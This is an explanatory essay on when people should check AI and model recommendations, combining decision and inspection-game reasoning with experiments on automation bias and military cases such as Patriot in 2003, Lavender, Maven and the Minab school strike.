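Checking can also be worthwhile at very low error rates if a mistake would do enough harm. Suppose an army would value the harm from a mistaken strike at $10 million, and a check costs the equivalent of $1,000 in time and catches 80% of mistakes. The officer should then check unless the believed chance of a mistake is below 1 in 8,000. Clean results on 300 strikes can show only that the error rate is probably below 1%, which is far too weak to justify skipping the check. An urgent threat could make delay much more harmful, and skipping the check might then be justified.

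### Once checking stops

The rule counts only the error that a check might catch now. But a check also provides evidence about later cases, and a bank that stops checking loses that too. Suppose the bank stops after 1,000 error-free cases, and the next approval is wrong. If someone found the error, the bank's estimate of the chance of an error would double from 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 1,000, and a check would again be worth $40. If nobody checks, the bank may keep its old estimate unless a customer complains.

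The problem is worse if the model deteriorates. Suppose a software update raises the true error rate to 1 in 100. A check is now worth $400, but the bank does not know this. Over the next 1,000 transfers it can expect ten wrong approvals and a loss of $500,000. Checking every transfer would have cost $25,000 and prevented about $400,000 of that loss. The bank's decision to stop checking was reasonable on the evidence it had, but it also cut off the evidence that could have led the bank to start again.

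Unlike ordinary deterioration, an adversary can wait until people stop checking. A fraudster might open a business account, send honest transfers for months, and attempt a large theft only once the bank has stopped examining the account's payments closely. Similarly, a state might hold back its decoys until enemy officers have got used to sound recommendations from their system.

The believed chance of an error, p, then depends partly on how often the bank checks, so it is no longer a fixed property of the model that the bank can learn from past cases. George Tsebelis (1989) used the term "Robinson Crusoe fallacy" for treating a thinking opponent like the weather, which does not respond to what people do. A bank that stops looking for fraud should expect more of it.

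### The inspection game

Game theorists study this situation as an inspection game, in which an inspector chooses whether to check and an opponent chooses whether to cheat. Much of the early work, in the 1960s, dealt with arms control. Neither side can safely stick to one choice. If a bank checks every transfer, fraudsters stay away, the checks find nothing, and the bank is tempted to stop. Once it stops, fraudsters attack, and the bank would do better to check again.

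The only stable outcome is for both sides to act at random, each at a rate that leaves the other with no better choice. Let x be the share of transfers the bank checks. Suppose a successful fraud gains the fraudster G, and getting caught costs the fraudster F, for example through the loss of useful accounts or a prison sentence. A check catches the fraud with probability s, so the fraudster breaks even when

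x × s × F = (1 − x × s) × G

which gives

x = G / (s × (G + F))

If G is $50,000, F is $200,000 and s is 0.8, then x is 25%. Fraud is then profitable on average only if the bank checks fewer than a quarter of its transfers.

The fraudster's attack rate settles where the bank breaks even on a check, which at the earlier costs is one fraudulent transfer in 1,600. The bank would gain by checking every transfer if attacks were more common, and by checking none if they were rarer. In the stable outcome, the bank therefore checks a quarter of its transfers and the fraudster attacks one in 1,600. Checks and losses together then cost the bank an average of $31.25 per transfer.

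The checks have to be unpredictable as well as frequent. If the bank checked every fourth transfer, a fraudster who worked out the pattern could use the other three. If analysts checked only transfers above $40,000, the fraudster could send $39,000.

A bank can do better if it commits in advance to a rate of random checks and fraudsters believe it. Rudolf Avenhaus, Bernhard von Stengel and Shmuel Zamir analyse this advantage, which they call inspector leadership, in *Inspection Games* (2002). In the example, a bank that always checks slightly more than 25% of transfers makes fraud unprofitable, so the fraudster stays away. The bank then pays about $6.25 per transfer for checks, a fifth of the earlier cost.

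But these checks then find no fraud. A manager who applied the checking rule to the bank's records would see thousands of clean results, conclude that the chance of fraud was far below 1 in 1,600, and cancel the checks. Fraud would then become profitable again, because it was rare partly as a result of the checks. To keep deterring fraud, the bank has to keep paying for checks that seem pointless individually.

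Even a firm commitment to checking deters only opponents who have enough to lose. Since a check misses a fifth of frauds, a fraudster whose every transfer was checked would still gain an average of $10,000 per attempt, before any penalty for getting caught. Fraud therefore stays profitable, however often the bank checks, unless getting caught costs the fraudster at least $12,500. A criminal using a stolen identity may lose only a disposable account, and an enemy army loses little when an officer recognises a decoy. Random checks can still reveal such attacks, but the bank or defending army then needs better checks or a way to make successful attacks less valuable.

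## What have experiments on military, financial and AI-assisted decisions found?

In the classic monitoring experiments, people watched gauges for faults that software had missed. Targeting officers and fraud analysts more often receive a recommendation about one vehicle or payment and decide whether to follow it. Researchers studying such decisions mostly measure commission errors, by giving people wrong advice and counting how many accept it. Many do, but in some experiments people also rejected good advice, or improved on a model by overriding it.

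### Identifying aircraft with AI advice

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person completed ten rounds, viewing a partly hidden aircraft for 7 or 10 seconds in each. In most rounds they gave a first answer, received advice supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still undergoing testing. They decided at random whether the advice was right, so it was wrong about half the time.

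Horowitz and Kahn also scored each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience of using it. In rounds with AI advice, people with the lowest scores changed their answers 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with middling scores and 16% for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. The result for the highest scores is the least certain because few people scored that high, and only 25 of the 9,000 people answered both factual questions about AI correctly.

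People who changed an answer did not necessarily over-trust the AI, because half the advice was right and most people needed help. They identified only 53% of the practice aircraft correctly, barely better than guessing. But the 25% rate for people with middling scores understates how often they switched when the advice differed from their first answer, which would have happened in only about half of the rounds. If they rarely changed an answer that matched the advice, they switched about half the time when it differed.

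People changed their answers most often for a well-tested human analyst, but when the adviser was still being tested, they followed the AI more often than the human. Among people who had done poorly in practice, the share of changes that corrected a mistake rather than introducing one rose with knowledge of AI, from about 50% to nearly 70%. Knowing about AI may therefore help people judge which advice to take, as well as making them warier.

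### Cadets and civilians

Horowitz and Kahn argued that the public was a reasonable stand-in for the junior military staff who would do this task, but a later experiment gives reason to doubt it. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the original sample who were no older than 25 and had attended university. After adjustment for practice scores, AI background and other differences, cadets switched to the wrong answer an estimated 8.3% of the time in the easier rounds with wrong AI advice, compared with 18.2% for civilians.

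Wrong advice can mislead only someone whose first answer was right, so these rates understate how often people with a correct first answer gave it up. During practice, cadets identified 77% of aircraft correctly and civilians 52%. If they did equally well in the easier rounds, cadets gave up a correct answer roughly one time in ten when the AI contradicted it, and civilians roughly one time in three.

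Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI explain the difference, but do not claim to have proved it. The cadets were better at the task, more of them studied technical subjects, and they took part in 2025, three years after the civilians. They were volunteers who earned a little course credit, and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey.

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5% against 4.6%), while the description made almost no difference to civilians. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. The cadets responded sensibly to what they knew, but the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong just as often as the other one. A supplier's assurances could lead an officer to over-trust a targeting model in the same way.

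Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice, which they call algorithm aversion, in about 45% of cases. This figure is probably far too high. It is a share of all easy rounds with AI advice, but only about half of that advice was correct, so cadets would have had to reject nearly 90% of the correct advice. That is hard to believe of people who got most of the practice aircraft right. The count seems to include people who kept a correct answer that the AI agreed with.

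### When the adviser has a better record

Neither aircraft experiment varied how often the AI was right, so neither can show whether a better record leads to more over-trust. *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, 2007) did vary it. Its 18 participants used software that was right 60% or 80% of the time to decide how to engage enemy targets. One version of the software only organised the relevant information, while three others also suggested what to do.

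People decided faster when the software was right. In the 80% condition, its mistakes reduced accuracy more when it suggested a decision than when it only organised information. In the 60% condition, mistakes reduced accuracy with both kinds of software. One possible reason is that people who expect a recommendation to be right do not compare the options themselves, while people given only information still have to. This fits the complacency explanation, but the sample was small, and even the more reliable software was wrong far more often than an army would probably accept.

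### Lenders and fraud analysts

An override improves a decision only if the person is right and the model is wrong. Suppose a model makes 500 mistakes in 10,000 loan decisions. A loan officer overrides 600 decisions, which corrects half of the mistakes but turns 350 good decisions into bad ones, so the total rises to 600. The bank could still lose less money overall if the 250 corrected mistakes would have cost much more than the new ones.

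Costello, Down and Mehta (2020) tested the value of human judgement in *Machine + Man*, a randomised field experiment on a platform that helps companies decide how much credit to give their business customers. The platform's model assessed each customer, and some lenders received a slider to adjust the assessment. These lenders had better credit outcomes on average than lenders without it. One likely reason is that they knew things about their customers that were not in the model's data. A fraud analyst who has never dealt with a customer may have much less to add.

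In *How Can I Choose an Explainer?* (Jesus, Belém and colleagues, 2021), a small group of professional fraud analysts reviewed real transactions using the transaction data alone, the data with a model's score, or the data with the score and an explanation of it. They were most accurate, but also slowest, with the data alone. Adding the score lowered their accuracy, and adding explanations recovered only part of the loss.

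The analysts may have made less effort to form their own view once they had a score. A bank might still accept somewhat lower accuracy on each alert if this let its analysts review many more alerts. But it could not assume that an analyst who sees the score adds as much as one who judges the transaction independently.

### Following a chatbot's wrong answers

A fraud model only scores payments, but people can ask a chatbot almost anything. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Wharton Executive Education (2026), describing the same research, says people now have the option to defer thinking on any question at any moment. The visible result in the experiments is the familiar commission error.

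Shaw and Nave used problems whose obvious answer is wrong. In a classic example, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10p, but it costs 5p. In the first of three experiments, 121 people solved seven such problems alone, and 238 could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o. For each problem, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short, confident explanation.

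People consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half of the problems. When they consulted it and its answer was wrong, they followed it 79.8% of the time.

| Condition | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

The 79.8% figure overstates the chatbot's influence. People without the chatbot got more than half of the problems wrong, presumably often by choosing the same tempting answer, so some who followed the chatbot would have made the same mistake alone. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm.

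People even did better on average with a chatbot that was wrong half the time, because its right answers helped more than its wrong ones hurt. If w is the share of problems on which it is wrong, and people's behaviour stays the same, their accuracy in percent is

71.0 − 39.5 × w

When w is about 64%, this equals the 45.8% that people achieved alone, so the chatbot would have made people less accurate only if it had been wrong more than about 64% of the time. The calculation treats every mistake as equally harmful, but in targeting some mistakes do more harm than others.

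A later experiment used a model that was usually wrong, so that relying on it could not be sensible delegation. According to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, accuracy fell from 27% without AI to 9% with it, and the share of people willing to admit they did not know fell from 44% to 3%. Paying people for good answers raised accuracy with AI only to 16%. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, confidence was also higher among people with the chatbot (77.0%) than among those working alone (65.3%), and people who received more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

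Shaw and Nave's second experiment tested whether time pressure made people more likely to follow the AI's wrong answers. Participants given 30 seconds per problem were less accurate when they worked alone, but they followed wrong answers about as often (72.3%) as people with unlimited time (74.6%). More time would help a hurried fraud analyst reason better, but might not make them more willing to contradict a model's score.

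Shaw and Nave's third experiment was more successful at getting people to reject wrong advice. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned at once whether each answer was right. They rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others, but still followed it in most cases. They also followed right advice slightly more often, so they were better at telling right advice from wrong. Because Shaw and Nave introduced the payment and the feedback together, it is unclear how much each contributed.

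### When a correction takes effort

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 US crowdworkers to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had written these suggested figures themselves and planted typical errors. Each person checked ten tables. In the first three, the suggestions were either all correct or all wrong. The researchers scored only the other seven, in which four suggestions were wrong.

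Half the participants could reject a suggestion with a click, while the others also had to enter the correct figure. The second group let more errors through but rejected fewer correct suggestions, so its overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% against 66%). However, there was no difference in a statistical model that took account of personal characteristics.

Suppose a bank's model is wrong on only one payment in a hundred. Analysts then have 99 chances to spoil a correct decision for every chance to fix a wrong one. If the bank made them justify every override in writing, their overall accuracy could rise even as they let more fraud through, and a manager who looked only at accuracy would think the rule had worked.

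The first three tables provided a small test of complacency. Beck and colleagues found no meaningful difference in how carefully people checked later suggestions after seeing three good ones or three bad ones. This counts against the idea that a few early successes make people careless. However, the three tables took only about three and a half minutes, whereas the gap in the monitoring experiments became substantial after about 20 minutes. The bad suggestions could also lower trust only if people noticed the errors.

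Participants caught 82% of wrongly typed figures and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that they could detect only by understanding the reporting rules. Someone who caught the typing errors and missed the rest might conclude that the AI was careless with digits but understood the rules well.

Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those with a favourable view of it, and were more accurate overall even though they rejected more correct suggestions. Shaw and Nave likewise found that people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. Scepticism was an advantage in experiments where about half the advice was wrong. With a model that is right 99.9% of the time, sceptics could spend hours checking correct outputs and overrule some of them.

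In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, a bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference. Together with the modest effect of payment that The Next Web reports, this suggests that feedback may have mattered more than money in Shaw and Nave's third experiment, though the comparison is loose because the tasks and payments differed.

### Why people also abandon good models

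In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey studied the opposite of over-trust. In several experiments, participants used business students' applications to predict how successful the students would be. Some participants first saw a statistical model's predictions for other students, along with the true results. All participants then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's later predictions or on a human's.

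People who had seen the model's predictions were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than the human. They lost more confidence after the model's mistakes than after a human's. In a bank, the same reaction could lead loan officers to drop a model that makes fewer mistakes than they do.

The reaction is not universal. In *Algorithm Aversion in Delegated Investing*, Germann and Merkle (2023) had young adults choose between a human fund manager and an investment algorithm. The participants cared about returns and had no strong preference for either. After poor results, they did not lose confidence in the algorithm faster than in the manager. Control may also matter. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) found that people were more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its predictions, even slightly. The lenders in *Machine + Man* had this kind of control.

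Algorithm aversion and over-trust can both occur because people react to the errors they see. Dietvorst and colleagues showed people the true result of every prediction, and therefore every mistake. Most operators learn about far fewer mistakes. In *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper on overloaded human reviewers, Naito (2026) points out that an organisation can respond only to the errors its reviewers detect.

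Suppose an army tries two targeting models on 10,000 images each, and both get 100 wrong. The first makes obvious mistakes, such as marking a lighthouse as a rocket launcher, and officers notice 90 of them. The second mistakes water trucks for rocket launchers, and officers notice only 10 of its errors. The first model therefore seems to be wrong 0.9% of the time and the second 0.1%. The officers may well drop the first model and rely on the second, even though they missed 90 of the second model's errors and only 10 of the first's.

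The feedback loop between less checking and fewer known errors can also run in reverse. An officer who catches an embarrassing error may check more closely, find more errors, and trust the model even less, although the model has not got worse. The same person could therefore rely too little on one model and too much on another, without any general bias for or against machines.

None of these experiments varied how visible errors were while keeping the number of errors the same, so this account remains an inference. Shaw and Nave's third experiment only partly supports it. People who received feedback rejected more wrong answers, as the account predicts. But they also followed right answers more often, when they should have followed them less often if seeing errors simply lowered trust.

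The type of choice may also explain some of the difference. Dietvorst and colleagues asked people to commit to the model or the human for a whole series of predictions, which encourages them to think about the model's record. A fraud analyst reviewing a single alert may consider only whether its score looks plausible. Managers at one bank could therefore reject a good model after a bad demonstration, while analysts at another accept nearly everything a worse model recommends.

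### What carries over to professionals at work

The main obstacle to applying these results is how often the advice was wrong.

| Experiment | Participants | Share of advice that was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | 9,000 adults | About half |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets and 702 civilians | About half |
| Rovira and colleagues | 18 people | 20% or 40% |
| Shaw and Nave | 1,372 people in all | About half |
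| Beck and colleagues | 2,784 crowdworkers | Four in seven of the scored suggestions |

Researchers use so many errors because rare ones would give them too few cases to study. Horowitz and Kahn's participants together received advice roughly 80,000 times. If one piece of advice in a thousand had been wrong, even this very large experiment would have produced only about 80 chances to follow bad advice.

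The percentages therefore do not carry over to a bank whose model is wrong once in a thousand payments. The bank's analysts may miss a larger share of errors than these participants did, because people in the visual search experiments missed more targets when targets were rare. But analysts also have training and account histories, and can phone the customer, which could help them catch more. Without measurements of analysts at work, nobody can say which effect is larger.

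Professional experience does not reliably protect people. The cadets resisted wrong advice better than civilians of a similar age, but the fraud analysts, whose job was to review transactions, became less accurate when they saw a score. West Point cadets are not yet officers, so Kahn and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment with serving officers at different stages of their careers, who may have had less training in AI.

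The stakes were also low. A participant who followed a chatbot's wrong answer lost at most 20 cents and a chance in a lottery, while an officer who approves the wrong target may kill people. That responsibility might make an officer check more carefully. It might also make the officer reluctant to overrule a system the army has approved, because the officer alone would then be responsible for any mistake.

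Most of the sessions were also too short for complacency to develop. The cadets typically finished in 12 minutes. Their experiment tested whether people accept bad advice from an unfamiliar system, not whether they stop checking a familiar one. It also did not measure omission errors, because nobody could change an answer in the rounds without advice. A cadet who rejected bad advice in the survey could still miss a launcher that the model had not marked after six months of good advice.

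## Do failures in defence fit the explanation?

Soldiers may work with the same system for years, so failures in the field could reveal effects of a good track record that a short experiment would miss. But these failures are harder to interpret, because several possible causes were usually present at once and much of the evidence comes from anonymous officials.

### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

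Patriot is an American air-defence system that shoots down aircraft and ballistic missiles. The version used in Iraq in 2003 classified each object on the radar using rules written by engineers, based on features such as speed and flight path. It did not use machine learning. The software could then recommend firing or, in its automatic mode, fire unless the crew stopped it.

On 23 March 2003, near the Kuwaiti border, a Patriot battery's software classified a British Tornado returning to base as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The battery's crew fired and killed both airmen. The next day, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot radar that had locked on to the aircraft, but nobody was hurt. On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system tracked a ballistic missile that did not exist.

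According to the UK Ministry of Defence's accident summary (2004), the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, so waiting might have saved the aircraft. But the battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and thought the Tornado was a missile coming for them. The Tornado's identification equipment gave no reply, probably because its power had failed. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not easily compare their radar picture with anyone else's.

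John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, blamed "unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation". In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he described an air-defence culture that taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. He linked this culture partly to Patriot's perceived success in the 1991 Gulf War, even though tests had already shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft.

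The 1991 record was also weaker than it looked. The US Army claimed that Patriot had succeeded in over 70% of its engagements in Saudi Arabia and over 40% in Israel. In 1992, the General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in only about 9% of engagements. Even a perfect record against ballistic missiles would have been poor evidence that the software could recognise a friendly aircraft.

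A very low error rate would not have prevented the losses in 2003 either. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties among some 60 Patriot batteries, creating millions of opportunities to misjudge a friendly aircraft. With two million opportunities, an error rate of one in a million would be enough to lose two aircraft.

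The complacency explanation therefore fits the Army better than it fits the crew that shot down the Tornado. The Army seems to have trusted Patriot too much because of its apparent success, and it passed that trust on to crews through training. The crew followed its training during one frightening minute, which does not necessarily mean that experience had made it careless.

### Lavender in Gaza

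In *Lavender* (2024), published by the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, the journalist Yuval Abraham described a machine-learning system that scored nearly everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. His main sources, six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, said that the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war that began in October 2023.

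The officers could have examined the intelligence behind each name, which might have shown that Lavender had marked someone who shared a militant's nickname or had received a militant's old phone. But according to Abraham's sources, officers often spent only about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a bombing. They used that time mainly to confirm that the target was a man, which could reveal an error only if Lavender had marked a woman.

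The sources also said that the army knew about the errors. Intelligence staff had checked several hundred names by hand and found that about 90% were right. About two weeks into the war, the army then approved wide use of Lavender's lists. From then on, officers had to treat a name on the list almost as an order, and did not have to find out why the system had chosen it.

At an error rate of 10%, about 3,700 of 37,000 names would be wrong. If the sample contained 300 names, the true error rate could plausibly have been from 7% to 14%, which would mean about 2,600 to 5,100 wrong names. These figures assume that the sample was representative and that the checkers recognised every mistake.

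The Israeli military disputed the account. It said it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it could attack, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. It has not published the sample or its approval records, so outsiders cannot check either version.

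If Abraham's sources are right, the officers knew that the system made errors, so they cannot have skipped checks because they thought it was nearly perfect. Its measured accuracy of 90% helped to justify checking less, but as a reason to accept the known errors. Relying on the system in this way would still be over-trust, given the harm that each error could do.

Other pressures could explain the brief checks equally well. Reviewing 37,000 names for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours, while ten minutes each would take more than 6,000. One source described constant pressure to produce more targets. Another said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, which is a reason to prefer the machine regardless of its track record.

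### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Military Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, reported at least 168 deaths, and Lawfare reported at least 175.

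The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval compound. Satellite images show that walls and separate entrances had divided it from the base by about 2017, but the main US targeting database still listed the site as a military facility. In 2019, an American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a system not connected to that database. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule.

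The error therefore began with a record that people had failed to update. The Maven Smart System may be part of the reason nobody caught it. Maven, made by Palantir, combines satellite images, drone video, intelligence reports and other data so that staff can choose targets and plan strikes on one screen. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven with its old classification, and the site became one of the recommended targets for the first day.

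The reviewers could have discovered the school in several ways. It had its own website, as Military Times noted, and a 2018 satellite image showed play markings and a football pitch. Reviewers could also have used an optional procedure to vet the intelligence behind the target, but The Decoder reported that it was unclear whether anyone had. Specialists in preventing civilian harm had routinely reviewed targets in recent years, but the Pentagon had cut US Central Command's team from ten people to one, and no specialist reviewed the site.

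Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation told journalists that some Central Command staff had relied too much on the AI in Maven, expecting it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. The officials did not know why the staff expected this. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

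In Lee and See's terms, this could be trust with poor specificity. Maven may have been very good at combining 150 kinds of data, and staff may have assumed that it also checked whether the data were true. But they could have assumed this on their first day using Maven. The published accounts give no evidence that Maven had reliably flagged stale entries in the past, so they do not establish that a good record led staff to expect it to do so.

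A few weeks after the strike, former officials had blamed people. Albergotti (2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the school was a fixed site on a list that analysts had compiled over decades. Albergotti argued that an AI system would have been unlikely to make this error, because comparing old and new images, or even searching the internet, could have revealed the school. Lawfare also argued that the real problem was how the Defense Department selected targets.

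The later accounts are consistent with the claim that people created the error. But Maven had processed the site, and some staff had expected it to find such errors, which weakens the claim that AI had no part in what followed. The New Indian Express pointed out that no available reporting shows that an AI system decided by itself to attack the school.

Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders all helped review targets, and confidence in the site's classification stayed high throughout. Five reviewers who start from the same database entry provide much less protection than five who each look for their own evidence. A rule requiring human judgement over the use of force would not have been enough, because people had approved the target.

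The reviewers were also short of time. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes. Suppose one database entry in 200 was badly out of date. A list of 1,000 targets would contain about five such entries. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. At the same rate, about 65 of those targets would have badly outdated entries. Faster planning can therefore increase the number of mistaken strikes even if the error rate stays the same.

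The Pentagon had not released its report by late September 2026, although the officials said it had been almost complete for months. The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran published an investigation that month, which found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, as Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reported, and that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target. The finding is not binding. A White House spokeswoman said the UN Human Rights Council, which received the mission's report, had "accomplished nothing for human rights", according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

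After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg, in a report carried by the Los Angeles Times, that the functions had already caught some anomalies. Staff now have better reason to expect a warning, but they could also become more likely to treat the absence of one as proof that a target is sound. No published figure shows how many stale entries the new functions miss.

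### A false report about a Chinese ship

In September 2026, CNN reported that a chatbot's mistake had nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East that spring. An analyst at Special Operations Command gave the chatbot information about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to Ynetnews's summary of the CNN report, the analyst then used AI again to write this up as a standard intelligence report.

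The analyst could have compared the chatbot's conclusion with the manifest and the intercepted communications, but it is not clear whether the analyst did. According to TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials*, nobody has disclosed what checks took place before the report circulated. Recipients could have asked for the evidence behind the report. Instead, commanders treated it as accurate and sent up aircraft. Officials did not examine it closely until shortly before the planned boarding, when they found the error and stopped the operation.

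CNN relied on anonymous sources. Four said the military had moved towards intercepting the ship, and two said armed personnel were preparing to board, according to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*. CNN could not find out what the ship was actually carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The Pentagon did not comment. Without the original documents, outsiders cannot tell whether the chatbot misread a clear manifest or guessed from an ambiguous one.

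The complacency explanation might fit the analyst if the chatbot had often given good answers before, but none of the accounts describes the analyst's earlier experience with it. Veteran intelligence officials told CNN that younger analysts who are used to such tools may trust them too readily. They also said AI was increasing the pressure to produce intelligence quickly. A hurried analyst might therefore have skipped the check even with an unfamiliar tool.

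The explanation fits the commanders less well. They apparently did not know that AI had produced the report, since officials discovered this only when they examined it. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* described the report as "formatted like any other". Because the analyst had put an unchecked answer in the usual format, the commanders may have trusted it based on the good record of ordinary intelligence reports, which human analysts had produced through a different process.

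These readers did not know that a chatbot had written the claim, so they could not take that into account when deciding how far to trust it. One of CNN's sources said the error was not an isolated case. There could be many such errors even if each answer is very unlikely to cause one. TechRadar reported that military staff had entered tens of millions of prompts into one Pentagon AI service within five months. If one prompt in 100,000 led to a false claim in a formal report, 20 million prompts would produce 200 such claims.

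### Early Maven in Somalia

A single failure cannot show whether a system makes failures more common. Shabibi (2026) tried to answer that question in *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, using data on US strikes in Somalia. According to the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, the US military introduced Maven's image recognition there in December 2017. Shabibi compared the two years before that date with the two years after.

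These figures come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a second-hand summary of the version in The Intercept. The deaths per strike are calculated from them.

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

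Most of the rise in deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The extra strikes therefore account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher number of deaths per strike accounts for about 19.

The strikes may not have become more dangerous. One in seven of 64 strikes is about 9, and one in five of 153 is about 31. If the strikes were independent and the risk had not changed, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in four. The figures support Shabibi's conclusion that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm, but they are too weak to show that it increased harm.

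In March 2017, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened a requirement for near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. Lower-ranking commanders could also approve strikes. The looser rules applied for about the last eight months of the earlier period and all of the later one, so a simple comparison of the two periods mixes the effect of Maven with the effect of the rules.

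A better comparison would be between strikes that used Maven and strikes that did not, in the same months and under the same rules. Outsiders cannot make this comparison because the Pentagon keeps secret which strikes Maven aided. Insiders may not be able to make it either, since a military spokesperson told Airwars (2026) and The Independent, when they asked about a 2024 strike in Iraq that killed a student, that the US military had "no way of knowing" whether it had used AI in specific strikes.

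The official casualty figure for these strikes was much lower than Airwars' count. According to The Intercept (2020), US Africa Command maintained that hundreds of air strikes and raids over more than a decade had caused only two civilian casualties in Somalia. A commander who believed this would have had reason to think the targeting process almost never failed. The gap between two casualties and at least 104 deaths in four years depends largely on whose reports an investigator accepts, and nobody has shown that the low official figure led commanders to check less.

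Maven's early record was poor. Bot Mutiny, citing The Intercept's account of Manson's book, reports that the first models were less than 30% accurate at detecting objects in new terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times less than 10% accurate. These figures are not specific to Somalia, but anyone who relied heavily on such models probably had some reason other than a record of the models usually being right.

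A correct detection can also lead to a disputed strike. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) draws on Manson's book to describe a 2019 attack near the Syrian village of Barisha, during the raid on the leader of Islamic State. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The survivor, a farm worker named Barakat, said the strike had killed two friends who were driving him home. The US military rejected his claim. If he was right, Maven had correctly detected a vehicle, and the fatal mistake was treating the people in it as a threat.

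### A good record or another reason to defer

Later versions of Maven also had an unimpressive record at recognising objects. Military Times reported in 2026 that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and that its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024, so the current system may be better. They also do not measure how well Maven plans strikes or detects stale intelligence, the functions that mattered at Minab.

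In the earlier example of a possible strike, an officer should check unless they believe the chance of a mistake is below 1 in 8,000. If 40% of a system's identifications are wrong, the chance of a mistake is 3,200 times that threshold. An officer who knew this and still skipped the check would need some other reason, such as a deadline or an order.

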